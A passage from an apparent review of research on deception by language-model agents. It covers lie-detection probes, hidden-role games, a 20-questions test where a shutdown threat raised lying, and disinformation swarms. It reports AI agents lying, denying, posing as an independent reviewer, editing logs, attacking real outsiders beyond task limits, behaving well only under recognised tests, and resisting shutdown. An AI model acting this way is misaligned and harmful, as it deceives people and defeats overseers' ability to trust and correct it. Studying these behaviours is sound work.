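|---|---|---|
| Ada (mafia) says it is a townsperson | Yes | Yes |
| Ada says, truthfully, that Dmitri quarrelled with Farid | No | Yes |
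| Elena (town) wrongly but sincerely says that Dmitri is mafia | No | No |
| A detective, to stay safe, says it is an ordinary townsperson | Yes | No |

The second and fourth rows provide the evidence that can distinguish these detectors, because in those rows a speaker's honesty does not match their role. Cui and colleagues' classifier would probably fail on both. A study that compares everything the mafia say with everything the town says cannot tell the detectors apart.

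von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, ran a comparable test on probes. They had three models play 15 characters who deny established facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and collected 8,916 responses. They counted a statement as a lie if it contradicted what the same model says as an ordinary assistant. In the first version of the test, the true answers came from the assistant and the false ones from the characters, so a probe could succeed just by noticing which prompt it was under. The second version placed both answers under the character's prompt. Many of the eight existing probes then failed.

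Three further tests showed what the probes had learned instead. In one, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The false answer, "[11]", follows the instruction, and the true answer, "(13)", breaks it. A probe that had learned to detect disobedience would label the true answer a lie. Another test made the false answer the more likely text, and the third gave it to a character who privately believed it. Each of the eight probes failed at least one test. A new probe, trained on simple facts including answers that conflicted with instructions, passed all three.

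These failures matter for hidden-role games. A mafia player that lies is obeying its prompt, and its lie is probably the model's most likely output. A probe that relied on disobedience or unlikely text would therefore tend to miss the lie.

The wording of a statement can also mislead a probe. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) reports that linear probes can confuse lying with negation, so that a true sentence containing "not" looks like a lie. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues found a related problem with models that deny knowing the answer to a dangerous question (*The Geometry of Lies*, 2026). In the Llama 3.3 70B data, 125 of 139 lies were denials of knowledge, so a rule that flags every such denial gets an AUC of 0.916 without access to the model's internals.

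Al Zami and colleagues built one detector from the difference between a model's average activations in deceptive and honest roles. They then kept only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer," so that the detector could not rely on wording. In Llama, 78 of these replies were lies and 112 were honest. On these replies, the detector did no better than randomly chosen directions might, because it had learned to recognize how denials are worded.

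A second detector compared questions the model could answer with questions nobody could, each followed by the same scripted denial. It could tell false denials from true ones in two models, narrowly in a third, and not in a fourth. When false alarms were limited to 1% in each data set, none of the six detectors tested caught half of the lies in any model.

The probes in *Telling FIBS* passed a similar test with matching denials, which is some evidence that they detect more than wording. But their results too can depend on the persona the model adopts. The researchers trained one model to steer business customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so, while behaving normally with free users. The probe flagged 94% of the false denials to business customers, but only 2% of the same denials to free users. Perhaps the model, in its free-user persona, no longer believed it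 had the goal. If so, those denials were sincere and the probe was right not to flag them, but anyone relying on it to find the hidden goal would have missed it.

### Would any cue survive a change?

Word cues are the least likely to last. The emotional cue in Chinese Werewolf depends on one Chinese word, and an English study would need a different dictionary. A cue can disappear quickly even within one model and one language. In Huang and Xiao's Mafia games, the absence of "I am a citizen" soon stopped being a cue.

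A probe's weights don't normally carry over to another model, because each model arranges its activations differently. *Telling FIBS* trained new probes for every model, so its results show that the training data work across models, not that a trained probe does. Nyoma got around this by describing each activation by its similarity to the activations from 48 neutral prompts, which were the same for every model, but so far only on small models and with lies the models were instructed to tell.

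Nearly every method has had trouble when the setting changed. One earlier probe for Llama 3.3 70B scored an AUC of 0.12 on the false denials of knowledge, which means it usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies. More varied training seems to help, and the FIBS probes were still improving when trained on their full data set. A fair test in a hidden-role game would use a model and a game absent from the training data. It would also score true and false statements by the same mafia player separately, so that recognising the player's role would not be enough to identify the lies.

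## Do agents deceive without being told to?

Most of the lies described so far came from agents prompted to play a deceiver. These lies show what agents can do, but not whether an agent given ordinary work would deceive someone.

Suppose Ada is an agent in a simulated town. Deception is instructed if Ada's prompt includes an order to mislead someone or a false story to tell. It is incentivised if the prompt includes a goal that deceiving others would help achieve, as in the game Mafia, but Ada chooses the method. It is unprompted if someone gives Ada a task with an honest solution, such as filling the café for a party, and Ada tells Clara that Dmitri is coming when he isn't. Ada has a goal here too, but whoever set the task didn't ask for deception or design it to reward deception.

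It is hard to separate deception that a prompt asks for from deception that it doesn't, because telling a model that it is mafia comes close to telling it to lie. But the distinction affects results. Shkolnikov's models, for example, were much more inclined to conceal when the prompt gave them a cover story as well as a motive.

### One staged lie, 38 models

DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, tested the effect of incentives with a single question. They wrote a fake transcript of a game based on Secret Hitler and put the model into the sixth round as the secret leader of the fascists. The other players demand to know which side it is on. The model will probably lose if it tells the truth and may win if it lies. The game has a law against lying, but nobody enforces it and the next president can pardon offenders.

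All 38 models lied at least once. The result didn't depend on the political theme, since all six models tested on a version with snails and slugs also lied.

"At least once" is a weak measure, however, because it depends on the number of trials. If a model lies with probability *p* in each trial, the chance of seeing at least one lie in *n* trials is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A model that lies 10% of the time would be caught lying in 96% of experiments with 30 trials, but in only 19% of experiments with two. DeLeeuw and colleagues ran between 2 and 30 trials per model and lost some of the records when accounts and a hosting service closed. The finding that all 38 models lied at least once suggests that many of them lie often in this situation, but it can't show how often, or which models lie most.

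DeLeeuw and colleagues also tried to stop the lying by adjusting the model's internal activations. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into thousands of separate features that another model then labels. In Llama 3.3 70B, they turned features with labels such as "tactical deception and misdirection methods" down and then up. The model still claimed to be a Snail when it led the Slugs, although the same technique did stop it from mentioning bananas. Perhaps the labels are wrong, or perhaps the network does not represent a bluff in a game as deception.

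Every version of the game rewards lying, so none can show how much of the lying is due to the reward. To measure that, an experiment needs a condition in which agents gain nothing by lying.

### Copying a conversation to expose a denial

*Lying to Win* (Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues, 2026) included such a condition in a version of 20 Questions. The model picks an object from a short list, such as apple, banana, orange and pear, and must keep to it for the whole game. The user asks yes-or-no questions about the object and then tries to name it. With each answer, the model must also write down its object and its reasoning.

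In an ordinary game, the answers alone would not expose a false denial, because a model that says its object isn't the apple may have picked the pear. Marioriyad and colleagues therefore copy the conversation just before the final guess, once for each object that fits the earlier answers, and ask about a different object in each copy. Baldelli and colleagues did much the same with hangman. An honest model says yes in exactly one copy. If it says no in all of them, at least one answer is false, because the object has to be one of those named.

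Marioriyad and colleagues measured the deception rate, which is the share of games in which every copy answers no, under three prompts. The first contained only the rules. The second added that the model loses if the user gets a yes to a question naming its object. The third contained a threat that a model that lost would be "immediately terminated and shut down".

| Model | Rules only | Loss defined | Shutdown threat |
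|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0% | 1.28% | 26.72% |
| Qwen-3-235B | 0% | 0.32% | 42.00% |

### Could it be confusion?

The model writes down which object it chose, and the copies include that text. This matters because an agent that never chose an object can deny every one without lying, like Shkolnikov's models with their list of ten options. The neutral condition is even better evidence. Each model played 300 games under the rules alone and never denied every object, so the copying procedure does not itself confuse the models.

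The threat might still confuse the models. The shutdown prompt, as printed, does not define losing, so unless Marioriyad and colleagues carried over the definition from the other condition, the models had to guess what would get them shut down. A model asked about the apple might also write that its object is now the pear, and then truthfully deny the apple. That would break the rule against switching, but it isn't quite the same as lying about the current choice. The deception rate counts only the yes and no answers, so it treats both as deception. Researchers could separate the two cases by comparing each "no" with the object the model wrote beside it. If the model wrote "apple" and denied the apple, its reasoning might also show whether it did so because of the threat.

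The percentages are also less precise than they look. The 300 games differ only in the category of object and the order of the list, and 120 of them use the same five planets. The models always gave their most likely answer, with no random variation, so many games are close to repeats. All three models are now old. The jump from near zero to 42% is too large to dismiss, but it doesn't show that Qwen-3-235B wants to survive. A threat to fine the user might have produced the same jump, and nobody tested one.

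### Announced attacks and real ones

The 20-questions test forces the model to answer a direct question. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) used a longer game in which agents could stay honest without obviously losing much. Twenty agents running on GPT-5 mini each managed industry and an army, and each could attack one neighbour per turn. Their industry and armies used up a shared biosphere, and everyone lost if it ran out. The researchers falsely told the agents that they could regenerate the biosphere. In most versions of the game, agents announced whom they would attack next turn, if anyone.

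Bhandary and colleagues matched about 18,700 announcements with what the agents then did, and counted three kinds of mismatch as lies:

| Kind of lie | Announcement | Next turn |
|---|---|---|
| Bluff | Will attack Boris | Attacks nobody |
| Diversion | Will attack Boris | Attacks Clara |
| Backstab | Will attack nobody | Attacks Boris |

By this measure, 44% of announcements were false when the prompt did not mention lying, and 65% were false when it permitted lying. Most of the increase came from diversions, which doubled from 17% to 34% of announcements. Backstabs stayed between about 0.4% and 2%.

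Bhandary and colleagues conclude that deception arose spontaneously, and that permission only increased it. But an announcement can turn out false because the agent changed its mind. An attacker wins only if its army is larger than its target's, and the agents saw their neighbours' current forces at the start of each turn. An agent that meant to attack Boris might find that Boris had armed in the meantime, and attack Clara instead. The 44% therefore includes an unknown number of plans that agents announced sincerely and later abandoned.

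The 21-point rise when agents had permission to lie is stronger evidence of deliberate lying, because there is no obvious reason why permission would make agents abandon honest plans more often. But this means the experiment's best evidence is about lying with permission, which matters less here than lying without it. To measure lying without permission, researchers could read each agent's private reasoning at the moment of the announcement, or ask a private copy of the agent what it really planned to do.

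The low rate of backstabs is also hard to interpret. Backstabs are counted as a share of all announcements, so the rate would be low if agents rarely promised peace, even if they often broke those promises. Giving agents a record of each neighbour's past honesty made backstabs rarer but left the overall rate of false announcements about the same. Either the prospect of a bad reputation didn't deter the agents from bluffing, or many of the false announcements weren't attempts to deceive.

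Without the record of past honesty, lying and attacks both increased when agents were allowed to lie, but the average survival rate rose from 26% to 40%. False threats may do less harm than false promises of peace, although a few groups that all used the same model are weak evidence for a general rule.

### A selfish doctor

A goal can lead an agent to hide information from its teammates even if the prompt never asks it to lie. In *Even More Deception*, Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues (2026) changed one player's goal in eight-player Werewolf but not its role. The ordinary goal is for the player's side to win, the selfish goal is only to stay alive, and the hostile goal is for the other side to win. Four models played 30 games for each combination of role and goal.

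The effect of selfishness is clearest in the doctor, who protects one player each night. Doctors running on Qwen 3.5 27B protected themselves 5.7% of the time with the ordinary goal and 38.0% with the selfish goal. For Gemma 4 31B, the rate rose from 15.3% to 70.3%. Selfish seers revealed their role or the result of a check in 37% of their statements, compared with 53% for ordinary seers.

A selfish player on the village side lowered the village's win rate by 13.75 percentage points on average, though with 30 games per setting, only a few of the individual drops were statistically significant. The selfish players didn't survive significantly more often. Hostile players did more damage, and in one setting a hostile seer lowered the village's win rate by 57 points.

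Giving an agent a hostile goal comes close to telling it to deceive, since a saboteur can hardly announce itself. The selfish goal is a better test of whether incentives lead agents to deceive. If a selfish doctor's teammates assume that it is guarding them, its silence maintains a false belief that helps it, which would be equivocation by omission. The win rates cannot show whether the teammates held this belief, and a villager who keeps quiet to avoid being killed may be cautious rather than deceptive.

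Fauchard and colleagues also compared the players' private reasoning with their public statements. The reasoning formed distinct groups by the player's goal, except that selfish and ordinary werewolves overlapped. These differences largely disappeared in the public statements. Other players would therefore have had trouble noticing the changed goal from conversation alone, even though no one had told the agent how to hide it.

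### Training on the reward

So far, the incentive has come from the prompt. An incentive can also change the model itself through reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts the network's weights to make high-scoring actions more likely.

In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained language models to play a game based on Among Us without examples of human conversation. They trained crew members to identify the impostor from the discussion, and rewarded them for messages that moved other crew members' beliefs towards the right answer. These crews won about twice as often as crews trained with standard reinforcement learning. The agents learned to accuse suspects and offer evidence.

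This result concerns detecting deceivers and doesn't establish that training makes agents better at deceiving. But the same approach could be used to train deceivers. Giving an impostor a reward for every drop in the crew's suspicion would target almost exactly what Mirakhor calls deceptive efficacy. Rewarding only wins would target it less directly. This limitation applies to a Werewolf agent that other researchers trained by reinforcement learning and tested with people, because winning at Werewolf depends on good detection as well as good lying.

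### Simulated towns with a rule against deception

Agents in a simulated town have much to do besides catching liars, so a lie there would be better evidence of unprompted deception. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes the company Emergence AI's much larger successor to Smallville. Each agent has a role such as engineer or conflict mediator, three kinds of memory and more than 120 possible actions. Agents can send messages, search the internet and vote on new rules, which need 70% approval.

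In the first experiment, published in May 2026, five towns ran for 15 days. According to Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, a web page about the project, each town had ten agents and rules that explicitly banned deception, theft and violence. The towns initially differed only in their models, but the outcomes ranged from stable self-government to the loss of the whole population. Agents running on the same model also behaved differently when they lived among agents running on other models. A model that is honest among copies of itself may therefore not be honest among other models, although these findings concern behaviour in general, not lying specifically.

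A second experiment made headlines in September 2026 for agents that reportedly lied, stole and voted to kill one another. The experiment involved seven towns and lasted 16 days, according to 华尔街见闻's *研究显示AI智能体在模拟实验中撒谎、偷窃，投票“杀死”同类*, a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's reporting. The researchers exposed the agents to phishing attacks and false information. In one scenario, agents accepted a false report from other agents without checking it and voted to "kill" another agent.

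The vote suggests that the agents were gullible, but not that any of them decided to lie unprompted. The company designed the scenario, and Akkil and colleagues note that their platform can run scenarios in which an agent sets out to deceive or impersonate others. If the company did so here, the lie was instructed. The agents also reportedly tried to conceal their activities, which would be more relevant if nobody had prompted it. But Akkil and colleagues' paper covers only the first experiment, and the press summary gives too little detail to show what the agents hid or why.

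### Invented reviewers

The strongest evidence of unprompted deception comes from an accident. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, set agents a hacking exercise in which they had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI gave them internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against misuse.

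AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that these occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs, or 21%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none in their 44 runs. Most of the actions were part of one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, so they were not independent.

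That agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project. It seems to have mistaken the project for part of the exercise. It looked up the maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, and wrote to them under invented names. Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, then warned a maintainer that the code was malicious, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026).

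The agent denied it. It then used a second account to pose as an unconnected person who had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong, according to Willison (2026), a programmer who reproduced parts of AISI's technical report on his blog. Next, it used the first account to thank the second for its "independent verification". The agent also edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

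Many of the lies in hidden-role games could be habits picked up from transcripts of such games, but this case is harder to explain that way. According to AISI's summary of the agent's reasoning, it planned to post the second comment a few minutes after the first so that it would look like independent feedback. Choosing the timing for its effect on a reader's beliefs is close to what Smith and colleagues require for strategic deception, although they would also want to see the behaviour change when those beliefs did.

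Demir realized that the agent's claims about the code were false but still believed it was human. In a Reuters interview carried by Carrier Management (2026), Demir recalled taking the agent for a human "because it was clearly lying to me". This was partly because Demir hadn't thought that an AI could lie to real developers.

### Was it really unprompted?

Nobody told the agent to deceive anyone, and AISI calls the deception a by-product of pursuing the task. But the set-up made deception more likely. The exercise was hard, and the prompt did not specifically forbid agents to use the internet against outsiders or to manipulate people. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the intended limits. AISI doubts that the faulty prompt is the whole explanation, because agents also overstepped in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

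Unlike planning a party, a hacking exercise also invites deception, because tricking people is a standard way to break into systems. Willison considered the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet access and the missing filters. That explains the attacks better than it explains why the agent invented a witness after someone had caught it. The incident therefore lies between incentivised and unprompted deception. AISI's task rewarded finding the data by any means that worked, but AISI had not meant to reward lying to strangers.

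*‘Oh my god!’: 1,206 AIs built their own secret chatroom* (Santos Paulo, 2026) reports another incident that month, in which OpenAI agents being tested broke into the company Hugging Face to cheat on their tasks and then tried to alter their activity logs.

It isn't known how often such things happen elsewhere. AISI stresses that it saw a small number of events under very specific conditions, and that it has no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. The rate of nine runs in 43 is for Mythos 5 in this exercise, with its filters off, and can't be applied to ordinary customers' use.

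### Did the agent think the people were real?

As of its August report, AISI could not say when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test. The answer affects what kind of deception this was. An agent that thinks the maintainers are characters in an exercise is still trying to make them believe something false, but it may regard the lie as a permitted move, like a bluff in the game Mafia.

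A follow-up in October made this defence less convincing. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested the model in simulated replicas of the exercise. As in July, Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated. This was true in the replicas, but the reasons it gave were invalid, and the same reasoning would lead it to conclude that real people were simulated too.

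Järviniemi and colleagues also asked the model directly about its situation, and found that it often attacked even in set-ups where it said an attack would harm real people. One explanation is that the model uses "this is only a simulation" as an excuse for something it would do anyway. Another is that it doesn't draw on its belief about real harm unless someone asks about it, much as some agents in hidden-role games report one suspicion and vote on another. Either way, if the model describes the victims as simulated in its private reasoning, that is poor evidence that it would have spared them had it thought they were real. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

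Newer models behaved better. AISI and Anthropic disagree about why, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The newer models may have had better training, or they may have realised that they were being evaluated. The improvement should carry over to real work if it came from training, but it may vanish when the models believe that nobody is checking if they behaved well only because they recognised a test.

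## How do groups of agents spread disinformation?

A deceiver in Mafia has to mislead a few players who know its name, can question it and can vote it out. An influence operation may address thousands of people who never speak to it and don't know that anyone is trying to deceive them. Failing to persuade any one reader matters little, and if a platform removes one account, the other personas carry on. Unlike a lone liar, the operation can also use its own personas to corroborate its claims.

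*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, Science, 2026) uses the term "synthetic consensus" for the false impression that many independent people agree, created by many accounts under one control. Even a true statement misleads readers if fifty invented people make it, because readers are deceived about who is speaking. The Mythos 5 agent that vouched for its own code under a second name did the same thing with only two accounts.

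### Why agreement persuades

Suppose a voter thinks there is a 20% chance that Sam, a candidate for mayor, took a bribe. The voter also assumes that people are twice as likely to accuse Sam if he did. Five strangers now make the accusation. If they are independent, each one doubles the odds:

0.25 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 8

Odds of 8 to 1 equal a probability of 89%. If one sincere person wrote all five posts, the odds should double only once, to a probability of 33%. If the writer would have accused Sam whether or not he was guilty, the probability should stay at 20%. In either case, a voter who ends up at 89% has reasoned correctly but started from the wrong number of witnesses.

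Independence mattered in the same way in Huang and Xiao's Mafia games, where a landslide vote was good evidence only if players had written their statements separately. Schroeder and colleagues write that the "wisdom of crowds", the finding that pooled judgements can beat experts, holds only if people judge independently. They add that people often follow what their peers seem to think more than the evidence, and that people convinced by a false consensus may spread it in good faith.

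Earlier, cruder networks of automated accounts faked agreement by repeating a message, but platforms could catch them because the accounts behaved too much alike. Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious swarm as a set of agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying their tone and content, adapt to how people respond, need little human supervision and can work across several platforms. The memory systems that keep one persona consistent would have to work for thousands of personas in a swarm.

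Disinformation can also reach language models. Schroeder and colleagues describe the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. They infer that the sites' main visitors are programs that collect training text for language models. A model trained on the copies might treat them as hundreds of independent sources.

### Ten operators among forty users

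In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) studied how much organisation such a group needs. They built a small imitation of Twitter with 50 agents, all running on Llama 3.3 70B. Ten were operators, prompted to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag that only they had at the start. The other 40 were ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter accounts from the 2020 US election. Half of these users leaned towards the campaign's side and half against it. At each step, an agent saw up to 100 posts, half from accounts it followed and half from random others, and could post, comment, re-share or follow someone.

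The operators worked under one of three conditions:

- **Common goal:** each operator knew the goal but not who the other operators were.
- **Known teammates:** the prompt also named the other nine.
- **Joint planning:** every five steps, the operators also saw how their posts had performed and each suggested three tactics. A separate agent merged the suggestions into a ranked list of five for everyone to follow.

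Each condition ran three times, for 50 steps. In the results below, density is the share of possible links between operators that formed, and reciprocity is how often those links ran both ways. A similarity score of 1 means two accounts wrote the same thing, and an overlap score of 1 means they re-shared the same posts.

| Measure | Ordinary users | Common goal | Known teammates | Joint planning |
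|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators' re-shares that went to other operators | | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Operators' comments that went to other operators | | 48% | 63% | 65% |
| Density | | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Reciprocity | | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Similarity of posts | 0.61–0.63 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Positive tone of comments within the group | 0.62–0.64 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Overlap in what they re-shared | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
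| Re-shares by ordinary users, per operator post | | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Comments by ordinary users, per operator post | | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

The operators coordinated about as closely when they knew who their teammates were as when they planned together. Each endorsement of a post gave other operators a reason to endorse it too, without anyone directing the group. For example, one operator re-shared a post because "it has already gained engagement from several teammates", and reasoned that another re-share would help it reach more people.

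Orlando and colleagues conclude that telling agents who shares their goal is enough to make them coordinate. They write in the main text that no operator received guidelines on coordination, but in the appendix that the second prompt added "explicit instructions for coordination". If it did, telling agents who shared their goal may not fully explain the change.

Even in the first condition, the operators sent 82% of their re-shares to one another, although each had only 9 fellow operators among the 49 other accounts. They probably recognized one another by the hashtag, since nobody else used it at first.

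The effect on ordinary users was smaller. As coordination increased, they re-shared operators' posts more often but didn't comment more, and the audience became no more diverse. The average cascade (a post plus the re-shares and comments that followed from it) grew from 3.84 to 4.56 posts. The hashtag's share of original posts rose from 42% to 54%, though it varied widely between runs in the first condition. Both increases seem to include operators promoting each other.

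More than 80% of the sympathetic users adopted the hashtag after seeing it in about ten operator posts or fewer, while opponents took longer. But re-sharing an operator's post counted as adopting its hashtag, and Orlando and colleagues note that using a hashtag doesn't imply agreement. They never asked the simulated users what they thought of the candidate. A random draw also helped determine the agents' actions, so the amount of re-sharing partly reflects a setting in the program and may not match that of real users, who scroll past most of what they see.

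### IO Factory

*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger simulation and shares three authors with the Science article. It gave each simulated user, or "civilian", a score from 0 to 10 for an opinion such as trust in public institutions, and ran each campaign twice, once with operators and once without.

The main experiments had 10,000 civilian agents. The campaign runs added 1,000 operators and a manager, which never posted but sent the operators private guidance. All the agents ran on Gemma 4 31B. A campaign went through ten phases, from studying the population to spreading material and assessing the results, and the program limited what operators could do in each phase.

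A post could affect a civilian only if it appeared in that civilian's view and the program recorded the encounter. A language model then judged the post, and a fixed formula changed the civilian's score:

change = p × t × u × r × λ × d × g

Here *p* is how persuasive the judge found the post, *t* is the civilian's trust in the source and *u* is a weight for that civilian. The factor *r* shrinks when the civilian sees the same post again, and λ sets how fast the opinion can move. The direction of the post is *d*, and *g* is the judge's confidence. With the invented values *p* = 0.6, *t* = 0.5, *u* = 1, *r* = 1, λ = 0.1, *d* = −1 and *g* = 0.9, a post attacking public institutions would lower a civilian's trust in them by 0.027, from 6 to 5.973.

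Olejnik and colleagues measured the campaign's effect as lift, the average movement towards its goal beyond what happened without it:

lift = q × [(end − start, with campaign) − (end − start, without)]

The factor *q* is 1 if the campaign is meant to raise the score and −1 if it is meant to lower it. Over 13 matched pairs of runs, one campaign raised trust in Russia by 0.130 points and support for eating insects by 0.132. Another lowered trust in public institutions by 0.336. All three changes are very unlikely to be due to chance, but they are small on a ten-point scale, given that about half of the civilians had some recorded interaction with an operator.

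The share of posts about a topic was only a rough guide to the size of the effect on opinion. By the end of the first campaign, about 2.9% of the civilians' measured posts were about Russia and 1.0% were about eating insects, although opinions on the two topics had moved equally far. In the second campaign, 43% of posts were about public institutions, about 15 times the share for Russia, but the effect on opinion was only about 2.6 times as large.

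Some of the movement is built into the formula, which pushes a civilian towards whatever view the judge finds in a post. The formula has no term for backlash or for how many people seem to agree. Ten personas that say the same thing in different words count as ten separate posts, so the experiment doesn't test whether apparent consensus persuades anyone. Because the comparison runs had no operators, the results show what happens when 1,000 accounts push a view, but not whether it matters that the accounts coordinate or pretend to be independent.

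The main achievement of Olejnik and colleagues is a system that makes every change of opinion traceable to the post that caused it. They ran a campaign with 100,000 civilians and 10,000 operators, mainly to show that the system works at that size. They state that their results do not estimate real-world persuasion.

Orlando and colleagues varied coordination, and Olejnik and colleagues measured a kind of opinion, but neither study did both. Combining the two would be a useful next step, though it would still not show whether simulated users respond as people do. Mooney and colleagues' experiments give reason to doubt that they do, because their agents often dropped views they had just professed.

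### Do such campaigns change minds?

The usual objection to warnings about influence operations, which Schroeder and colleagues cite themselves, is that earlier operations had little effect. In 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that employed people to run false accounts, targeted American voters on Twitter. Just 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and a later study found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout.

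They answer that people had to write, schedule and revise that campaign, and agents could do the same work faster, more cheaply and with constant testing. This makes a larger campaign likely, but it does not show that the campaign would reach beyond the same few readers. In Orlando and colleagues' simulation, better coordination did not broaden the audience. Schroeder and colleagues also point out that the agency wanted to spread distrust as well as opinions. Some operators may welcome exposure, because people who learn that many accounts are fake may begin to doubt the real ones. A study of voting intentions would not measure that effect.

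An experiment on Reddit came closer to measuring persuasion. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran undisclosed AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post an opinion, invite objections and award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments. Some used invented identities, including those of a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers later disclosed the experiment to the forum's moderators, who told its members in April 2025. Amid the protests that followed, the researchers agreed not to publish.

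Their draft paper compared three kinds of comment. For the first kind, a second model guessed the poster's age, gender, politics and other traits from earlier posts, so that the model writing the comment could tailor its argument. These comments earned a delta about 18% of the time, compared with 17% for comments without tailoring, 9% for comments from a model trained on the forum's past successful comments, and about 3% for human commenters.

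These differences are large, and real people awarded the deltas without knowing that they were answering a machine. But they had come to the forum to hear objections, and people can award a delta for a good argument without any lasting change of mind. The researchers did not randomly assign posters to human or AI replies, so the 3% includes any hurried or careless comments people left. The comparison also does not show how much the false identities contributed. Tailoring added almost nothing, which is some evidence against the fear that a campaign can win readers over just by learning enough about them.

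The experiment also did not test a swarm. A researcher checked each comment before it was posted, and the accounts did not support each other to create a false majority. The results suggest that a single AI comment can persuade people who are open to argument. It remains untested whether twenty AI comments that agree with each other would persuade people who are not open to argument.

### Agent-run accounts in 2026

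Later operations have relied much more on agents. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026), a New York Times investigation, described campaigns in which hundreds of agents opened false accounts on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X and filled them with false posts. The operators used Chinese open models, which anyone can download and modify, and in most cases had turned off the safeguards. Unnamed US officials said this was one of the first times that agents running on such models had handled every stage of a campaign, including coordinating the messages. The people who had studied the campaigns considered them crude. According to a reprint, *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), investigators traced the Chinese and Iranian campaigns to states and two others to Israeli companies.

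Meta had already removed what appears to be the same Iranian network. Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) reported that it had only four Facebook and 31 Instagram accounts. Its personas were activists, students and graphic designers in American cities, and about 79,400 accounts followed at least one of the Instagram accounts, according to Combat Antisemitism Movement's *Meta Removes Iran-Linked Network That Faked American Personas to Sway US Political*. The personas posted memes against the Republican Party and tagged journalists and politicians. The followers are evidence that the personas attracted attention, but not that they changed anyone's mind, and some of the followers may have been fake.

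Sources disagree about how much of one Israeli campaign was automated. A US official said that agents working for IntelEye, a firm in Tel Aviv, had created thousands of accounts, which posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu before an election. IntelEye's co-founder, Maor Sellek, said that the firm had bought 10,000 accounts and handed them to agents, according to *NYT*, The Jerusalem Post's summary of the investigation. Only about 1,000 of the accounts worked. Sellek also said that the project was defensive research and that the agents' comments, meant to boost engagement, were not very successful. If Sellek is right, the agents ran the accounts but did not build the network, and most of the accounts failed before the agents could post from them.

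People seem to do more of the work in the operations OpenAI has found on its own service. The operators typically combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026). In one case from that report, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, and ChatGPT refused, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) notes. OpenAI saw signs of a "large-scale, resource-intensive" effort behind this user, which suggests that the effort was not fully automated.

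OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a partly automated operation. Its operators invented American and Chinese immigrant personas and asked ChatGPT for code to log in to several platforms and manage interactions there. Other operations relied more on a respectable front than on volume. Paganini (2026), in *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*, describes a supposed think tank that published its own index of national "sovereignty". OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, covers two operations involving invented journalists and another think tank, though one also posted comments in bulk.

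OpenAI's cases probably understate how automated disinformation campaigns have become. The company can see only what people do with its own models, and an operator who wants agents to work unsupervised has good reason to choose an open model that no company can switch off. All public reports are also biased towards failed campaigns, since they cover only those that somebody caught.

Some operations fake public agreement without needing many personas. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes a Russian network that invented a research institute to poll people in Moldova. The surveys asked emotional, leading questions, and the network advertised the answers as reliable statistics.

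None of these reports measured an effect on opinion. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, argued in 2024 that AI helps operators produce material but not get it in front of people credibly (Michigan Public, 2024). Agents now do some of that distribution too, by opening accounts, replying to strangers and gathering followers. DiResta (2026) writes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that it is still an open question whether the people they reach believe them.

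### Finding the people behind the accounts

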